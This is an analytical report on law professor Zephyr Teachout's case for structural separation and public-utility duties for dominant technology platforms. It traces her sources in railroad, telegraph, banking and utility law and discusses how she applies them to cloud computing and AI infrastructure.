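# Zephyr Teachout on Structural Separation and Public-Utility Regulation for AI Infrastructure

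## Who is Zephyr Teachout, and which legal traditions does she draw on?

Zephyr Teachout is an American law professor at Fordham University in New York who writes about monopoly as a problem for democracy. Outside law schools, she is best known for running against Andrew Cuomo in the 2014 Democratic primary for governor of New York, where she won about a third of the vote. She argues that a company that owns infrastructure other businesses depend on should not also compete with those businesses, and that whoever owns such infrastructure should have to serve everyone on fair terms. She developed these arguments about Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple, and has since extended them to cloud computing and artificial intelligence. American legislatures had already imposed versions of both rules on railroads, telegraphs, banks and power companies, and she bases much of her case on that record.

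Her scholarship began with corruption. *Corruption in America* (2014) argued that the American constitutional system contains an anti-corruption principle which the modern Supreme Court has discarded, according to Fordham Law School's faculty page, *Zephyr Teachout*. *Break 'Em Up* (2020) argued against monopoly. Between the two books she ran for Congress and for New York attorney general, and lost both races. She later took leave to serve as special adviser and senior counsel for economic justice to Letitia James, the attorney general who had beaten her. Fordham's faculty page dates that move to 2021, but Fordham Law News' *Zephyr Teachout To Join NY Attorney General's Office* (2022) dates it to January 2022. She now writes the "Anti-Monopolist" column in The Nation, and her next book, *Anti-Monopoly*, comes out in January 2027.

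Teachout's base in the anti-monopoly movement was the Open Markets program at New America, a Washington think tank. She became a fellow there in 2014, by her own account in The Intercept's *How I Got Fired From a D.C. Think Tank* (2017), and stayed affiliated for three years. In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for abusing its dominant position. Barry Lynn, who ran the program, praised the fine and urged American enforcers to "cleanly separate ownership of the network" from ownership of what is sold on it, a rule Teachout would later propose to Congress. Google and its executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, had been large donors to New America. Within days, New America's president told Lynn that his team had to leave. Teachout blamed Google, but a company spokesperson denied that Google had any part in the decision, according to The Intercept's *Google-Funded Think Tank Fired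 Google Critics After They Dared Criticize Google* (2017).

The team re-formed as the Open Markets Institute, independent since September 2017, and Teachout agreed to chair its board. The American Economic Liberties Project followed in February 2020, led by a former deputy director of Open Markets. Its *Our Story* lists Teachout as both a board member and a senior adviser. When she later backs the cloud plan in the Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, she is supporting a proposal by close colleagues, not her own.

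### Monopoly as private government

Since the late 1970s, American antitrust enforcers have mostly asked whether a merger or business tactic will make consumers pay more or get less, a test known as the consumer welfare standard. Teachout thinks this test misses the main danger because she regards a monopoly as a form of private government. In *Testimony of Zephyr Teachout, Fordham Law School* (2020), written for the House antitrust subcommittee, she quoted a 1948 dissent by Justice William O. Douglas: "all power tends to develop into a government in itself."

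Six years earlier, she had given the idea a more analytical form with Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission. *Market Structure and Political Law* (Teachout and Khan 2014) sorted corporate power by the public function it resembles: setting policy, regulating markets, or taxing. A fourth category, "dominance", covered other political effects. Teachout and Khan wrote that Bank of America and Exxon govern people's lives in a way that the local ice cream store does not.

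Her later examples illustrate these categories. In her testimony, she accused the big platforms of levying "private taxes" on suppliers and cited Amazon's seller fees, which she put at an average of 30 percent of each sale. She and the law professor K. Sabeel Rahman gave an example of regulation: when Facebook changed its policy on fact-checking political advertisements, candidates and parties adjusted at once. In *From Private Bads to Public Goods*, Rahman and Teachout (2020) judged the announcement more powerful than any recent ruling of the Federal Election Commission.

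If Teachout is right, a low price is little evidence that a company's power is acceptable, because the owner of a free service can still set rules for millions of people who have no vote on them. But "private government" can't be measured the way a price can, so a judge would struggle to decide how much of it is too much. Teachout would leave that question to Congress, which can set limits by statute without requiring proof of harm in each case, and nearly all the precedents she draws on are statutes.

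### Common carriage and utility duties

A common carrier is a business, such as a railroad or a telephone company, that must serve everyone who asks on equal terms. That duty is part of public-utility regulation, the broader body of law that imposes duties such as equal access, fair prices and public oversight on providers of essential services. A non-discrimination rule requires a provider to offer the same terms to similar customers, including its own businesses. Rate regulation puts a provider's prices under public control. Interoperability is the ability of competing systems to work together, so that customers can switch between them or combine them.

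The classic setting for such rules is a natural monopoly, a market that one provider can serve more cheaply than several. Three parallel railway lines to the same farm town would be wasteful, so the law leaves the single line in place and regulates the terms on which its owner sells access.

Teachout's leading example is the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. She describes it as the first federal anti-monopoly law and says it made railroads post their prices and charge equal rates. The text in National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* supports her account of these rules. It required "reasonable and just" charges, banned special rates and rebates, and made every railroad print its fares and keep copies in every depot. It also required railroads to exchange traffic with connecting lines on equal terms, an early interoperability rule, but did not require them to let rivals run on their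 tracks.

Congress created a five-member Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce the Act but gave it little power to do so. The legal historian James Ely, in the symposium by Kearney, Speta and colleagues, *125 Years Since the Interstate Commerce Act*, writes that the Commission could strike down an unreasonable rate but could not set a reasonable one in its place. When a railroad ignored an order, the Commission had to go to court, where judges heard the facts afresh. The Supreme Court confirmed both weaknesses in 1897. In 1903 the Commission reported that its orders had "no binding effect", and in 1906 Congress gave it the power to set rates.

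Teachout concedes that the Act was a "partial and imperfect" answer to what the farmers' movement had asked for. The history supports the harsher conclusion that a duty to treat customers equally is only about as effective as the regulator's power to enforce it. Congress abolished the Commission in the mid-1990s and gave its successor, the Surface Transportation Board, limited powers over railroads. Railroads still have a basic duty to carry freight on reasonable request.

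Her history of the telegraph needs more correction. Rahman and Teachout recount that Western Union bought more than five hundred rivals and then favoured its own clients, and that Congress responded with the Telegraph Act of 1866. To encourage competitors, the Act let any telegraph company that accepted its terms build lines along post roads and across public land. Western Union still absorbed its two largest rivals that same year and dominated the business for decades, so Rahman and Teachout are wrong to say the Act "blocked any private company from gaining monopoly control" of the new medium. The financier Jay Gould later took over Western Union, and they themselves name his control of the telegraph as a driving force behind the reforms that followed.

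The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 is a sounder precedent. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mann-Elkins Act*, it declared telegraph and telephone companies to be common carriers and put them under the Interstate Commerce Commission. The Communications Act of 1934 moved them to a new Federal Communications Commission and copied its carrier rules from the railroad statute. The 1934 Act, much amended, is still in force, so telegraph and telephone regulation has lasted best of all the precedents Teachout uses.

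Critics of the tradition blame more than weak enforcement for its failures. Adam Thierer, answering an earlier essay by Rahman in Boston Review, argued that utility rules discouraged new entrants and investment, and that the regulated companies frequently captured their regulators and turned public duties into private privileges. The charge has force against any scheme in which an agency and a single large company deal with each other year after year, but less against a flat prohibition, which leaves less to negotiate.

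### Rules that separate businesses

Structural separation is one such prohibition, which bars a company from owning infrastructure while also running a business that competes with those who depend on it. A line-of-business rule is a form of structural separation that confines a company to one specified kind of business or keeps it out of others. A company carries out a separation through divestiture, the sale or spin-off of part of its business.

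The two traditions address the same conflict of interest differently. A railroad that owns a coal mine profits from delaying a rival's coal. A non-discrimination rule forbids the delay but leaves the motive in place, so someone has to catch violations. Structural separation removes the motive by barring the railroad from owning the mine. In 2020, Teachout cited three federal laws to Congress to show that such rules have a long American history.

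The best known is the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which underwrite and trade securities. In 1999 Congress repealed the sections that had kept the two kinds of bank from belonging to the same corporate group, and today's large banking groups contain both. The surviving part of the act still prohibits a deposit-taking bank from underwriting most securities itself.

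Teachout also draws on the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which targeted the pyramids of holding companies that controlled much of the country's electricity and gas. She stressed its rule that a company under the Act could not make an acquisition unless the Securities and Exchange Commission first approved it with the public interest in mind, which made scepticism of mergers the default. Another provision, which generally limited each holding company to a single integrated utility system and businesses reasonably connected with running it, is more relevant to her purposes. Her testimony mistakenly describes the Act in the present tense. Congress had repealed it in 2005 and left federal energy regulators with narrower powers to review mergers and inspect company books.

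Her third example comes closest to the digital economy. Under the Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984, a telephone company could not supply video programming to customers in its own telephone territory. Cable companies needed the telephone company's poles and ducts to string their wires, and a telephone company that also sold television would have had a strong incentive to obstruct their access. Congress repealed the ban in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. By then, several federal courts had held that it violated the telephone companies' right to free speech. The same objection could be raised against any rule that keeps an infrastructure owner out of a business that supplies words and images.

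None of the three laws remains fully in force. They show that Congress can separate industries by statute and that a separation can last a long time, about seventy years for the utility holding companies. They also show that the separated industries keep lobbying and that Congress may eventually give way. Teachout would accept this but draw the opposite lesson from her critics, since she counts the 1996 Act among the political decisions that let a few companies take over the media.

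### Brandeis against Croly

Teachout placed these episodes in a longer history in *We Were Founded on Anti-Monopoly Principles*, a June 2026 essay for the 250th anniversary of American independence (Teachout, 2026). The essay begins with the Boston Tea Party, which she reads as a revolt against a bailout for the British East India Company. It then covers the farmers' campaigns against the railroads and a quarrel among reformers in the early twentieth century.

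Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later sat on the Supreme Court, wanted to break up monopolies and spread capital widely. Teachout says his programme combined strong labour with breaking up the big banks and forbidding people from sitting on the boards of several companies at once. She groups the civil rights leader W. E. B. Du Bois with Brandeis. Herbert Croly, a writer whose 1909 book *The Promise of American Life* influenced Theodore Roosevelt, thought giant corporations were inevitable and even useful, but lacked supervision. He wanted expert administrators to steer them for the public good.

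Teachout clearly sides with Brandeis, whose camp she calls "the anti-monopolists." In her account, "Crolyism" returned in the 1970s and unwittingly helped Milton Friedman's campaign for deregulation, since both trusted experts to say that bigness was harmless. She finds the same quarrel inside Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, where early planners set prices and production targets for whole industries before a later group turned to breaking up concentrated power. She places the separation of the banks in that later turn, although Roosevelt signed the laws behind the bank separation and the planning programme on the same day, June 16, 1933.

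Teachout's position contains a tension, because Brandeis's tool was separation, while utility regulation looks much like Croly's approach of leaving a monopoly intact under the supervision of an expert commission. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which she counts as a victory for the anti-monopoly farmers, was the model for such commissions. Her best answer is in her 2020 paper with Rahman, which treats utility duties as a complement to breakups. They wrote that even after a breakup they would see value in "some degree of consolidation in key communications tools", and that those tools would need rules. They also preferred rules that change how a company makes money to arrangements that trust its managers to behave. On this view, Croly's error was to offer supervision as a substitute for breaking companies up. The paper lists how the two remedies should fit together among the questions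 for later work.

### The layers of AI

Applying any of this to AI requires knowing who depends on whom. For convenience, this report divides the AI supply chain into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The division is not Teachout's own. In *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech*, Teachout (2025) refers to "models, chips, and data centers" and complains that people discuss AI as though nobody owned these things.

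The bottom layer is the specialised chips that do the calculations, and Nvidia is the leading seller. Cloud computing means renting storage and computing power in someone else's data centres. Amazon is the largest provider, with 29 percent of revenues against Microsoft's 20 and Google's 13, according to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* in Issues in Science and Technology. The next layer is the models, trained systems that produce text, images or computer code, such as Anthropic's Claude models. Applications are products built on models for a particular use, such as the software that the start-up Harvey sells to law firms.

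Google operates in all four layers. It designs its own AI chips, rents out computing through Google Cloud, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its search engine and office software. Economists call this vertical integration, meaning that one company owns several stages of a supply chain. Investment can also tie the layers together. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* documents that Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic. Both companies also rent computing power to Anthropic while training models that compete with its model, Claude.

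## What did she propose for the big technology platforms, and how would the rules work?

In 2020 the House antitrust subcommittee, which was investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, asked outside experts whether existing law could deal with these companies. Teachout (2020) answered in April that it could not, and urged Congress to pass a "single line of business" rule requiring each of the largest technology companies to pick one business and leave all the others. She repeated the proposal in her October testimony. In February she had also published a paper with Rahman on treating the platforms as public utilities, and in April she and two colleagues proposed breaking the companies up first and regulating them afterwards.

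### One company, one business

The rule starts with a size test. Teachout suggested three measures: a company's revenue, its role in collecting and selling data, and its "consumer footprint", which presumably means how many people use it. She set no figures, but she quoted as a model an early text of a California bill, AB 1790, which covered any online marketplace with more than 200 million active customer accounts that also offered goods or services from companies it did not own. That wording fits Amazon but would miss Google's search engine, which is not a marketplace, and probably Facebook's social network, so Congress would need other definitions for them. The wording also leaves open whether the 200 million accounts must be American.

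A company over the threshold would then choose its primary business and get out of the rest. In her examples, Teachout expects Facebook to keep its social network and give up Messenger and WhatsApp, and Google to keep search and give up Google Shopping. In October she added that Google would also give up YouTube and Google Flights. Apple could no longer sell apps that compete with those that depend on its App Store. She proposed no timetable for these divestitures and named no agency to supervise them.

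Her most developed example is Fulfillment by Amazon, a service that independent sellers on Amazon's marketplace can pay to store, pack and ship their goods. Other warehouses and carriers could do the same work, but Amazon also decides which sellers shoppers see first, and Teachout told Congress that sellers had to buy the service to get preferred treatment. In December 2019 Amazon also barred sellers from using FedEx's ground service for Prime orders, a ban it lifted a month later. Sellers under such pressure can't simply pick the cheapest or fastest warehouse. If Amazon had to leave the warehouse business, it would lose its main reason to steer them, and Teachout expects rival firms would then compete for the work. She would also close Amazon's lending arm, which she says Amazon uses to control how sellers behave.

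Teachout cited Lina Khan for the underlying diagnosis. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, Khan (2019) argued that a dominant platform has a conflict of interest when it competes with the businesses that rely on it to reach customers. Khan would ban the platform only from activities that compete directly with its business customers, leaving the company free to enter markets that don't rely on the platform. Teachout's rule would keep it out of those markets too.

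Platforms have no conflict of interest in unrelated markets, so Teachout justifies that extra breadth on financial grounds. In her October testimony, she accused them of using profits from their chokepoints to subsidise "adventures into new markets", where they repeat the same tactics. The argument is serious, but it depends on a prediction about how the companies will behave in each new market, and she offered little evidence for markets far from the original platform.

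Khan also addresses how to tell one product from two, a problem Teachout passes over. When the government accused Microsoft of tying its web browser to Windows, Microsoft replied that technology improves by adding functions to old products. Khan would borrow the courts' test, which asks whether consumers want to choose the two products separately, and would have regulators revisit the answer over time. Teachout treats Messenger as a separate business from Facebook. Facebook could reply that private messages are a feature of any social network, and somebody would have to decide. Teachout considers simplicity the main advantage of her rule, but disputes like this would make it much less simple.

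A single-line rule stops a company from spreading into other businesses but does not address its dominance in the business it keeps. Facebook and Instagram, for example, are both social networks, so a company confined to social networking could arguably keep both.

### Why she would not wait for the courts

Teachout also wanted agencies to bring more antitrust cases under existing law, but she thought that after forty years of weak enforcement, cases alone would not break up the markets quickly enough. Stricter merger review would come too late for mergers that had already happened.

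The other obstacle is precedent. Predatory pricing means selling at a loss to drive out a rival, and courts now require so much proof of harm that Teachout thinks the law barely deters anyone from doing it. Her example is Diapers.com, an online seller of baby goods. The House investigation showed that Amazon was prepared to lose $200 million to drive it out of business, and Amazon later bought it. She asked Congress to pass a law overriding the predatory-pricing decisions and *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), in which the Supreme Court made it harder to sue a business that serves two groups of customers at once, as most platforms do.

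Figures from Hal Singer, an economist who testifies in antitrust cases, support her point about speed. In *Reviving Competition, Part 1*, Singer (2021) reported that the average monopolisation case between 1990 and 2007 took 35 months in the lower court, before any appeal. He noted that a court can order damages for an overcharge years later, but nobody can compensate the public for a product that a discouraged inventor never built.

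Conduct rules would be faster than lawsuits, but Teachout told Congress that without separation a platform's favouritism towards its own products would "always be a problem". Apple, for example, removed several parental-control apps from its App Store around the time it launched its own version, Screen Time. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, told the subcommittee that Apple had acted to protect children's privacy, but Representative Lucy McBath pointed out that Apple later let the apps back in without privacy changes. A regulator enforcing a fairness rule would have to detect such excuses every time, usually while knowing less than the company about how the product works.

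### Platforms as utilities

Even a perfect separation would not fix some of the problems Teachout complained about. Since 2019 Amazon has run its own procedure for patent disputes between sellers. Each side deposits $4,000, a lawyer chosen by Amazon reads short written arguments, and the loser's deposit pays the lawyer. Neither side can demand documents from the other or appeal. Amazon could run the same procedure if it owned only its marketplace. Teachout therefore called separation "a necessary part of any solution" but not sufficient, and the remaining problem that concerned her most was advertising.

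Her paper with Rahman explains why. Targeted advertising uses data about each person to choose which advertisements to show them. Rahman and Teachout argue that a platform that depends on it for revenue has reason to watch its users closely, keep them online as long as possible and promote whatever inflames them. They add that the platform's rules can change overnight and that each user sees a different version of a supposedly shared space. They ask readers to imagine a public library financed the same way, which would record every page turned and put the most outrageous books by the door.

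Their remedy is to ban targeted advertising on essential communications infrastructure. They present this as an adaptation of utility law, since regulators have long controlled how utilities earn money. Platforms would remain private and probably charge fees instead, which the authors expect to be modest. Facebook had about 2.2 billion users and a little over $55 billion in annual revenue, so each user brought in about $25 a year, or roughly $2 a month.

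The sum is right and shows that the money at stake per person is small, but it does not show what a platform would charge. It is a worldwide average, and Facebook earned more than $100 per user in the United States and Canada in 2018. A fee would also drive some users away, and a social network loses value for everyone when people leave. However, the ban would still allow advertisements matched to the page rather than the person, so fees would not have to replace all the revenue.

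The advertising ban does not require experts to set a price. But if Facebook charged fees instead and its users had no alternative, it could raise the fees at will. Rate regulation is the traditional remedy, though utility commissions are in tension with Teachout's preference for breaking up power. Rahman and Teachout do not say whether they would regulate rates in this case, or which parts of a technology conglomerate count as utilities.

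### Break up first, then regulate

Teachout answers some of this in her third text of 2020, *Addressing Facebook and Google's Harms Through a Regulated Competition Approach*, written with Matt Stoller and Sarah Miller of the American Economic Liberties Project, which published it. They propose that Congress or the courts first break up Facebook and Google, which they call "too big to regulate", and that regulators then set rules for the smaller companies that result. They warn that an agency regulating the intact companies would inevitably fall under their influence, because the companies know far more about their business than any official does. This is the best reply to Thierer's point about captured regulators, although a smaller monopoly can capture a regulator too.

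Stoller, Miller and Teachout also propose a test for deciding which services to regulate as communications networks. A service qualifies if it is large enough to be infrastructure for a community and if people have fewer than three reasonable alternatives for getting or sharing important information. The test applies to individual services rather than whole companies, so Google's search engine could qualify even if its document storage did not.

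Their break-up would go further than the single-line rule in one respect and would divide the companies in several ways at once:

- By function, Google's search engine would part from its maps, YouTube and the Android phone system, and so would have no reason to favour them.
- Between rivals, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp would become competitors, which closes the gap in the single-line rule.
- Between production and distribution, the index of web pages behind Google's search engine would become a separate business that supplied many competing search sites, much as Google once supplied Yahoo.

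Interoperability would follow, so that a user of a new social network could still reach friends on Facebook. The authors would eventually bar dominant communications networks from selling any advertising, with the ban on targeting as an intermediate step. That bar is itself a line-of-business rule, and it combines Teachout's two traditions.

The plan would still need experts, however. It would have Google share its mapping data with competitors on "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory" terms. Someone would have to decide what price is reasonable, which amounts to rate regulation. Teachout can fairly say that breaking up the companies would leave fewer prices for officials to set, but she has not shown that it would leave none.

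### The cost of forbidding integration

In March 2020, Thomas Hazlett, a former chief economist of the Federal Communications Commission, raised the main economic objection before a Senate committee. Hazlett (2020) was answering Khan, but his argument applies more strongly to Teachout's broader ban. He relied on a 2007 research survey by the economists Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade, who concluded that vertical integration usually benefits consumers as well as companies, often even in concentrated industries. His examples include Westinghouse, which opened a radio station in 1920 because few people would buy its receivers when there was nothing to listen to, and Amazon's cloud business, which developed inside a retailer.

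The Westinghouse example falls outside Teachout's size test because the market barely existed and Westinghouse did not control a dominant platform in it. Hazlett's figures on Amazon are harder to answer. In its early years Amazon itself sold 97 percent of the goods on its site, but by 2018 its share had fallen to 42 percent. Hazlett asks why Amazon built such a popular service for independent sellers if it wanted to drive them out.

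The best answer comes from Hazlett's own estimate that Amazon earned about $40 billion from independent sellers in 2019, around a quarter of their sales. A platform that collects that much has a strong incentive to keep its sellers in business and charge them heavily, which is what Teachout accuses Amazon of doing. But part of that money pays for storage and shipping, and neither Hazlett nor Teachout separates the cost of those services from the profit.

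The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, in *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly*, cites Teachout's book *Break 'Em Up* when he criticises people who would break up platforms "with little thought about the impact on output or consumers". This is a fair criticism of her submissions, which don't estimate what separation would cost. A later paper, *Evaluating Antitrust Remedies for Platform Monopolies* (2023), used a model of Facebook calibrated with surveys of American users and found that the most damaging break-ups were those that undercut network effects, the value each user gets from the presence of others. That is a strong argument against splitting up a social network, but a weaker one against selling off Google Shopping. Interoperability could also preserve much of the value of network effects, if it worked.

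### Singer's tribunal

Singer shares Teachout's view of the problem but prefers a different remedy. He would let platforms sell their own products but forbid them to favour those products over others. His model is a 1992 law that lets independent cable channels bring complaints against cable companies that own rival channels. Under Singer's plan, a business that complained to a new tribunal would have to show that its product was similar to the platform's own, that the platform treated it worse because it was independent, and that this seriously hurt its ability to compete. It would not have to prove that consumers paid more. The tribunal could order the platform to stop and to pay the lost profits. If a platform kept offending, the tribunal could order separation.

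This would preserve whatever benefits integration brings. Cable cases took about 18 months, roughly half as long as antitrust cases. The NFL Network and a regional sports channel got relief, but two other channels won before the commission's judge and then lost on appeal. Singer concedes that platforms could use their better information and greater resources to game the system, and that some may already be too powerful to govern. Teachout would take that as an argument for separating them at the start.

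Singer also pointed out a problem with separation that her proposal does not address. A rule about ownership does not restrict contracts, so even if Amazon owned no warehouses, it could still push its sellers towards one warehouse company in return for a payment. He would therefore add a ban on exclusive deals. He asked the subcommittee to draft two bills, one for each approach.

### The free-speech objection

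Platforms can invoke the First Amendment against such rules, as the telephone companies did against the ban on supplying video. Rahman and Teachout answered with two Supreme Court cases. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Court refused to let a news agency use press freedom as a defense against antitrust law. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), which concerned a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations, the Court called public access to many sources of information a government purpose "of the highest order". The Court sent that case back for more evidence and upheld the law only in 1997, by five votes to four, though Rahman and Teachout say it upheld the law in the 1994 case. In 1994 the Court also treated cable companies as speakers with their own First Amendment rights, which helps the platforms.

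In 2021, Texas passed a law that forbade large social media platforms to remove or demote posts because of their viewpoint. In January 2024, Teachout joined four other scholars, including Tim Wu and Lawrence Lessig, and the American Economic Liberties Project in the *Brief of Law and History Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2024), filed in *NetChoice v. Paxton*. The Supreme Court decided that case together with a Florida case, *Moody v. NetChoice*. The signers said they would not support a law like Texas's in their own states, since it could spread hateful speech, but they defended Texas's power to pass it. They took no position on Florida's law.

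They relied mainly on *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), in which the Court let California require a shopping mall to admit people collecting signatures. They argued that a social network, like a mall and unlike a newspaper, is open to everyone. They now set *Turner* aside, arguing that a law requiring carriage of particular stations differs from one that treats all speakers alike. In *Economic Liberties and Legal and Historical Scholars File Amicus Brief*, Teachout also warned that new First Amendment protections from a broad ruling would obstruct AI regulation and stronger antitrust laws. Opponents rejected the whole analogy. The advocacy group TechFreedom called the curation of expression "antithetical to the concept of common carriage".

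The Court's July 2024 decision went mostly against her side. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the two laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also held that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges posts in a feed under its own content rules. Texas, the opinion held, may not override those choices to get what the state considers a better balance of views. Kagan wrote that *PruneYard* was different because the mall's owner was not engaged in expression.

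A common-carrier rule for curated feeds would therefore be very hard to defend in court. The Court did not decide whether states may impose such a duty on direct messages, payment services or online marketplaces, where a company has less claim to be expressing anything. It did not rule on separation either, and *Associated Press* still supports applying general competition law to companies that deal in speech, although a statute aimed at a few named platforms would be easier to challenge. Platforms would surely contest the ban on targeted advertisements by citing *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing.

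### What Congress did

The subcommittee's Democratic staff endorsed structural separation in their October 2020 final report. Crandall and Hazlett (2022) note that by June 2021 the House was considering six bills aimed at the big technology companies. One of them, Representative Pramila Jayapal's Ending Platform Monopolies Act, contained the separation rule. The bill covered platforms with at least 50 million monthly American users or 100,000 American business users, if their owner also had annual sales or a market value above $600 billion. It would have barred the owner from running other businesses that sold through the platform or created a conflict of interest with it. This rule is much closer to Khan's version than to Teachout's, because a company could have kept unrelated businesses.

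The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 21 votes to 20. The full House never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. Committees in both chambers approved a separate non-discrimination bill, close to what Singer wanted, but neither chamber held a floor vote on it. Congress enacted only the two most modest of the six bills, which raised the filing fees for large mergers and helped state attorneys general keep their antitrust cases in the courts they had chosen.

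## How does she apply these ideas to cloud computing, chips and AI models?

Teachout wrote about AI infrastructure in a June 2025 column for The Nation, more than two years after the House separation bill lapsed. She takes a clear position on cloud computing but says much less about chips and AI models.

### AI as somebody's property

Teachout thinks the ownership of data centres shapes politics in a similar way to land. In her comparison, flat ground along the Hudson River suited large estates worked by tenants, and hierarchical local government followed, while the stony hills of Vermont suited small farms and town meetings. She thinks the word "cloud" makes the political influence of data centres hard to see. Data in the cloud sits on servers that somebody owns, in places such as Virginia and Arizona.

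She objects to the common view that technology is a neutral tool, which she finds in remarks by Barack Obama and Noam Chomsky. Chomsky's example was a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. The comparison works badly for rented computing, because a provider can raise the price in the middle of a customer's project, while someone who owns a hammer has already paid for it.

Teachout writes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the cloud market. Relying on the Open Markets Institute's report, she accuses them of hiding their prices, charging customers different amounts for the same service, making it hard to leave and using their power in other markets to steer customers to their own services. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 addressed hidden prices and unequal charges on the railroads.

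She adds that the three companies use their position to shut out competitors in AI, though she names no developer they have shut out. She bases this complaint on a principle of her own, which she also applied to Amazon's marketplace: a company that owns infrastructure and also runs services on it has an "untenable conflict of interest".

Teachout also worries that one of the three could collapse. Hospitals could then close and businesses could fail, she writes, and society now depends on these companies more than it depends on the big banks. Separation would do little to reduce this risk. If Amazon sold its cloud business, the same hospitals would rely on the same data centres under a new owner. The risk would fall only if the cloud business were split into several companies, or if customers could move quickly to another provider.

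### Remedies for the cloud only

Teachout's column takes two remedies from the Open Markets Institute. Cloud providers would have to offer fair and equal access, under public oversight and rate regulation. The big three would also have to "divest their interests", since an essential service can't coexist with monopoly ownership.

She doesn't explain which interests the cloud companies would sell. They could sell their cloud businesses and keep their AI models, or keep the cloud and sell whatever competes with their cloud customers. Either sale would end the conflict of interest, but the resulting companies would be very different.

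The order of the remedies is also odd, given her earlier work. She presents utility duties as the immediate step, but in 2020 she, Stoller and Miller argued that Google and Facebook were too big to regulate and that Congress or the courts should break them up first. If they were right, an agency setting Amazon's cloud prices before any divestiture would face the same problem. The best defence of starting with utility duties is that breakups are slow. The government sued AT&T in 1974 and the company was not broken up until 1984, so customers might want some protection in the meantime.

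Teachout proposes no separate rule for chips or models. She mentions them alongside data centres only as things that people own and govern, much like a factory. In her June 2026 feature for the 250th anniversary of independence, she complains that Google owns "a big chunk of the cloud" as well as YouTube, and she calls the people fighting data-centre projects heirs of the Boston Tea Party, but she doesn't propose a rule about who may own a chip designer or a model developer.

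Her principle would apply to both. Anthropic has the same conflict one layer up, because it sells its models to companies that make coding tools and also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. A ban on this would follow from Teachout's views, but she hasn't proposed one.

### Amazon under the 2020 rule

Teachout came closest to a rule for Amazon's cloud in an April 2020 submission to Congress, five years before the column. *Comments of Zephyr Teachout, Fordham Law School* (Teachout, 2020) listed cloud computing among Amazon's ventures, along with films, music streaming, lending and logistics. She wrote that all of them posed some risk to the markets Amazon was entering, but she worked out the consequences only for logistics and lending. The steps below apply her single-line rule to the cloud and are not her own text.

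Amazon meets the size test through its marketplace, so it must choose a primary business. It could choose its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services, which has earned more than half of the company's operating profit in recent years, though most people would expect it to keep the shop. Either choice would separate retail from cloud and end some conflicts of interest. Netflix, for example, runs on Amazon's cloud while competing with Amazon's films.

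Spinning off Amazon's cloud business would not settle the conflict that matters most for AI. Amazon trains its own models and rents computing power to Anthropic, which trains competing ones. Whether the new cloud company could keep its models depends on how broadly a "line" of business is defined. A broad definition would treat renting out a server and renting out a model that runs on it as one service, which the customer pays for on one bill. If the definition is narrow enough to make them two services, the company would have to give up its models.

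Khan's test is whether customers want to choose the products separately. This favours the narrow definition, because businesses can already get Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Teachout's treatment of Messenger as a separate business from Facebook also supports the narrow definition. But her rule doesn't settle which definition applies, and Amazon's lawyers would have good reason to argue for the broad one.

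The separated cloud company might then fall outside the rule. The Californian wording that Teachout borrowed covers only very large online marketplaces, while Amazon Web Services has too few customers to meet the threshold and mostly sells its own services. Once separated from Amazon's shop, it could move into models, chips and applications without limit. Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, could do the same.

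This is a fault in the borrowed wording, which Teachout offered only as an example. Congress could fix it by counting business customers or revenue from rented computing, though someone would still have to choose the threshold.

### What electricity suggests about a regulated cloud

Teachout is scathing about rate regulation's long record in electricity. In her April column *Americans Are Being Bled Dry by Hidden Taxes*, Teachout (2026) blames high power bills on three "private taxes". They include a "war tax", the effect of the war with Iran on natural gas prices, and an "AI tax", the cost of supplying data centres. She writes that wholesale prices have risen by well over 250 percent in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern areas where developers are building data centres.

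The "utility tax" matters most for her cloud plan. States give investor-owned utilities a monopoly in a region and let them lobby for higher rates, and Teachout says these companies have overcharged Americans by $5 billion a year for thirty years. She doesn't show how the figure was calculated. Americans spend roughly $500 billion a year on electricity, so the overcharge would be about 1 percent of that. If her number is right, the commissions have held prices down better than she implies.

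Prices are only part of the problem. A commission typically lets a utility recover its costs and earn a set return on its investments. When that return is generous, the utility makes more money by building more, whether or not it's needed. Under the same formula, a cloud company would make more money by buying more chips. Officials would have to judge whether each enormous purchase was sensible, for chips that can be out of date in a few years rather than power lines that last for decades.

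Regulated companies also have a strong interest in who regulates them. AI Now Institute's *Corporate Power* reports that Dominion Energy, Virginia's state-regulated monopoly, spent $650,000 backing a candidate for attorney general, an office meant to hold utilities to account. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could spend many times more than Dominion.

A utility has a duty to serve everyone who requests service, including data centres. The principle Teachout would apply to the cloud therefore helps to produce the "AI tax" she objects to.

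Her main remedy for electricity is local public power. She wants every state and local government that can afford it to build its own solar, wind and water systems, and she wants states to stop utilities from merging. The equivalent for computing would be a city or a university running its own servers. She hasn't proposed that, and it would work only for some purposes. A modest public data centre could run an open-weight model, which its developer has trained and published for anyone to download. It could not train a leading model from scratch, because training takes a vast number of chips working together and scales down much less well than solar power.

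In both columns, Teachout pairs rate regulation with a change in ownership, through divestiture for the cloud and public ownership for electricity. If Congress regulated cloud prices but let the big three keep their cloud businesses, it would recreate in computing the arrangement she condemns in electricity.

### How concentrated is the cloud?

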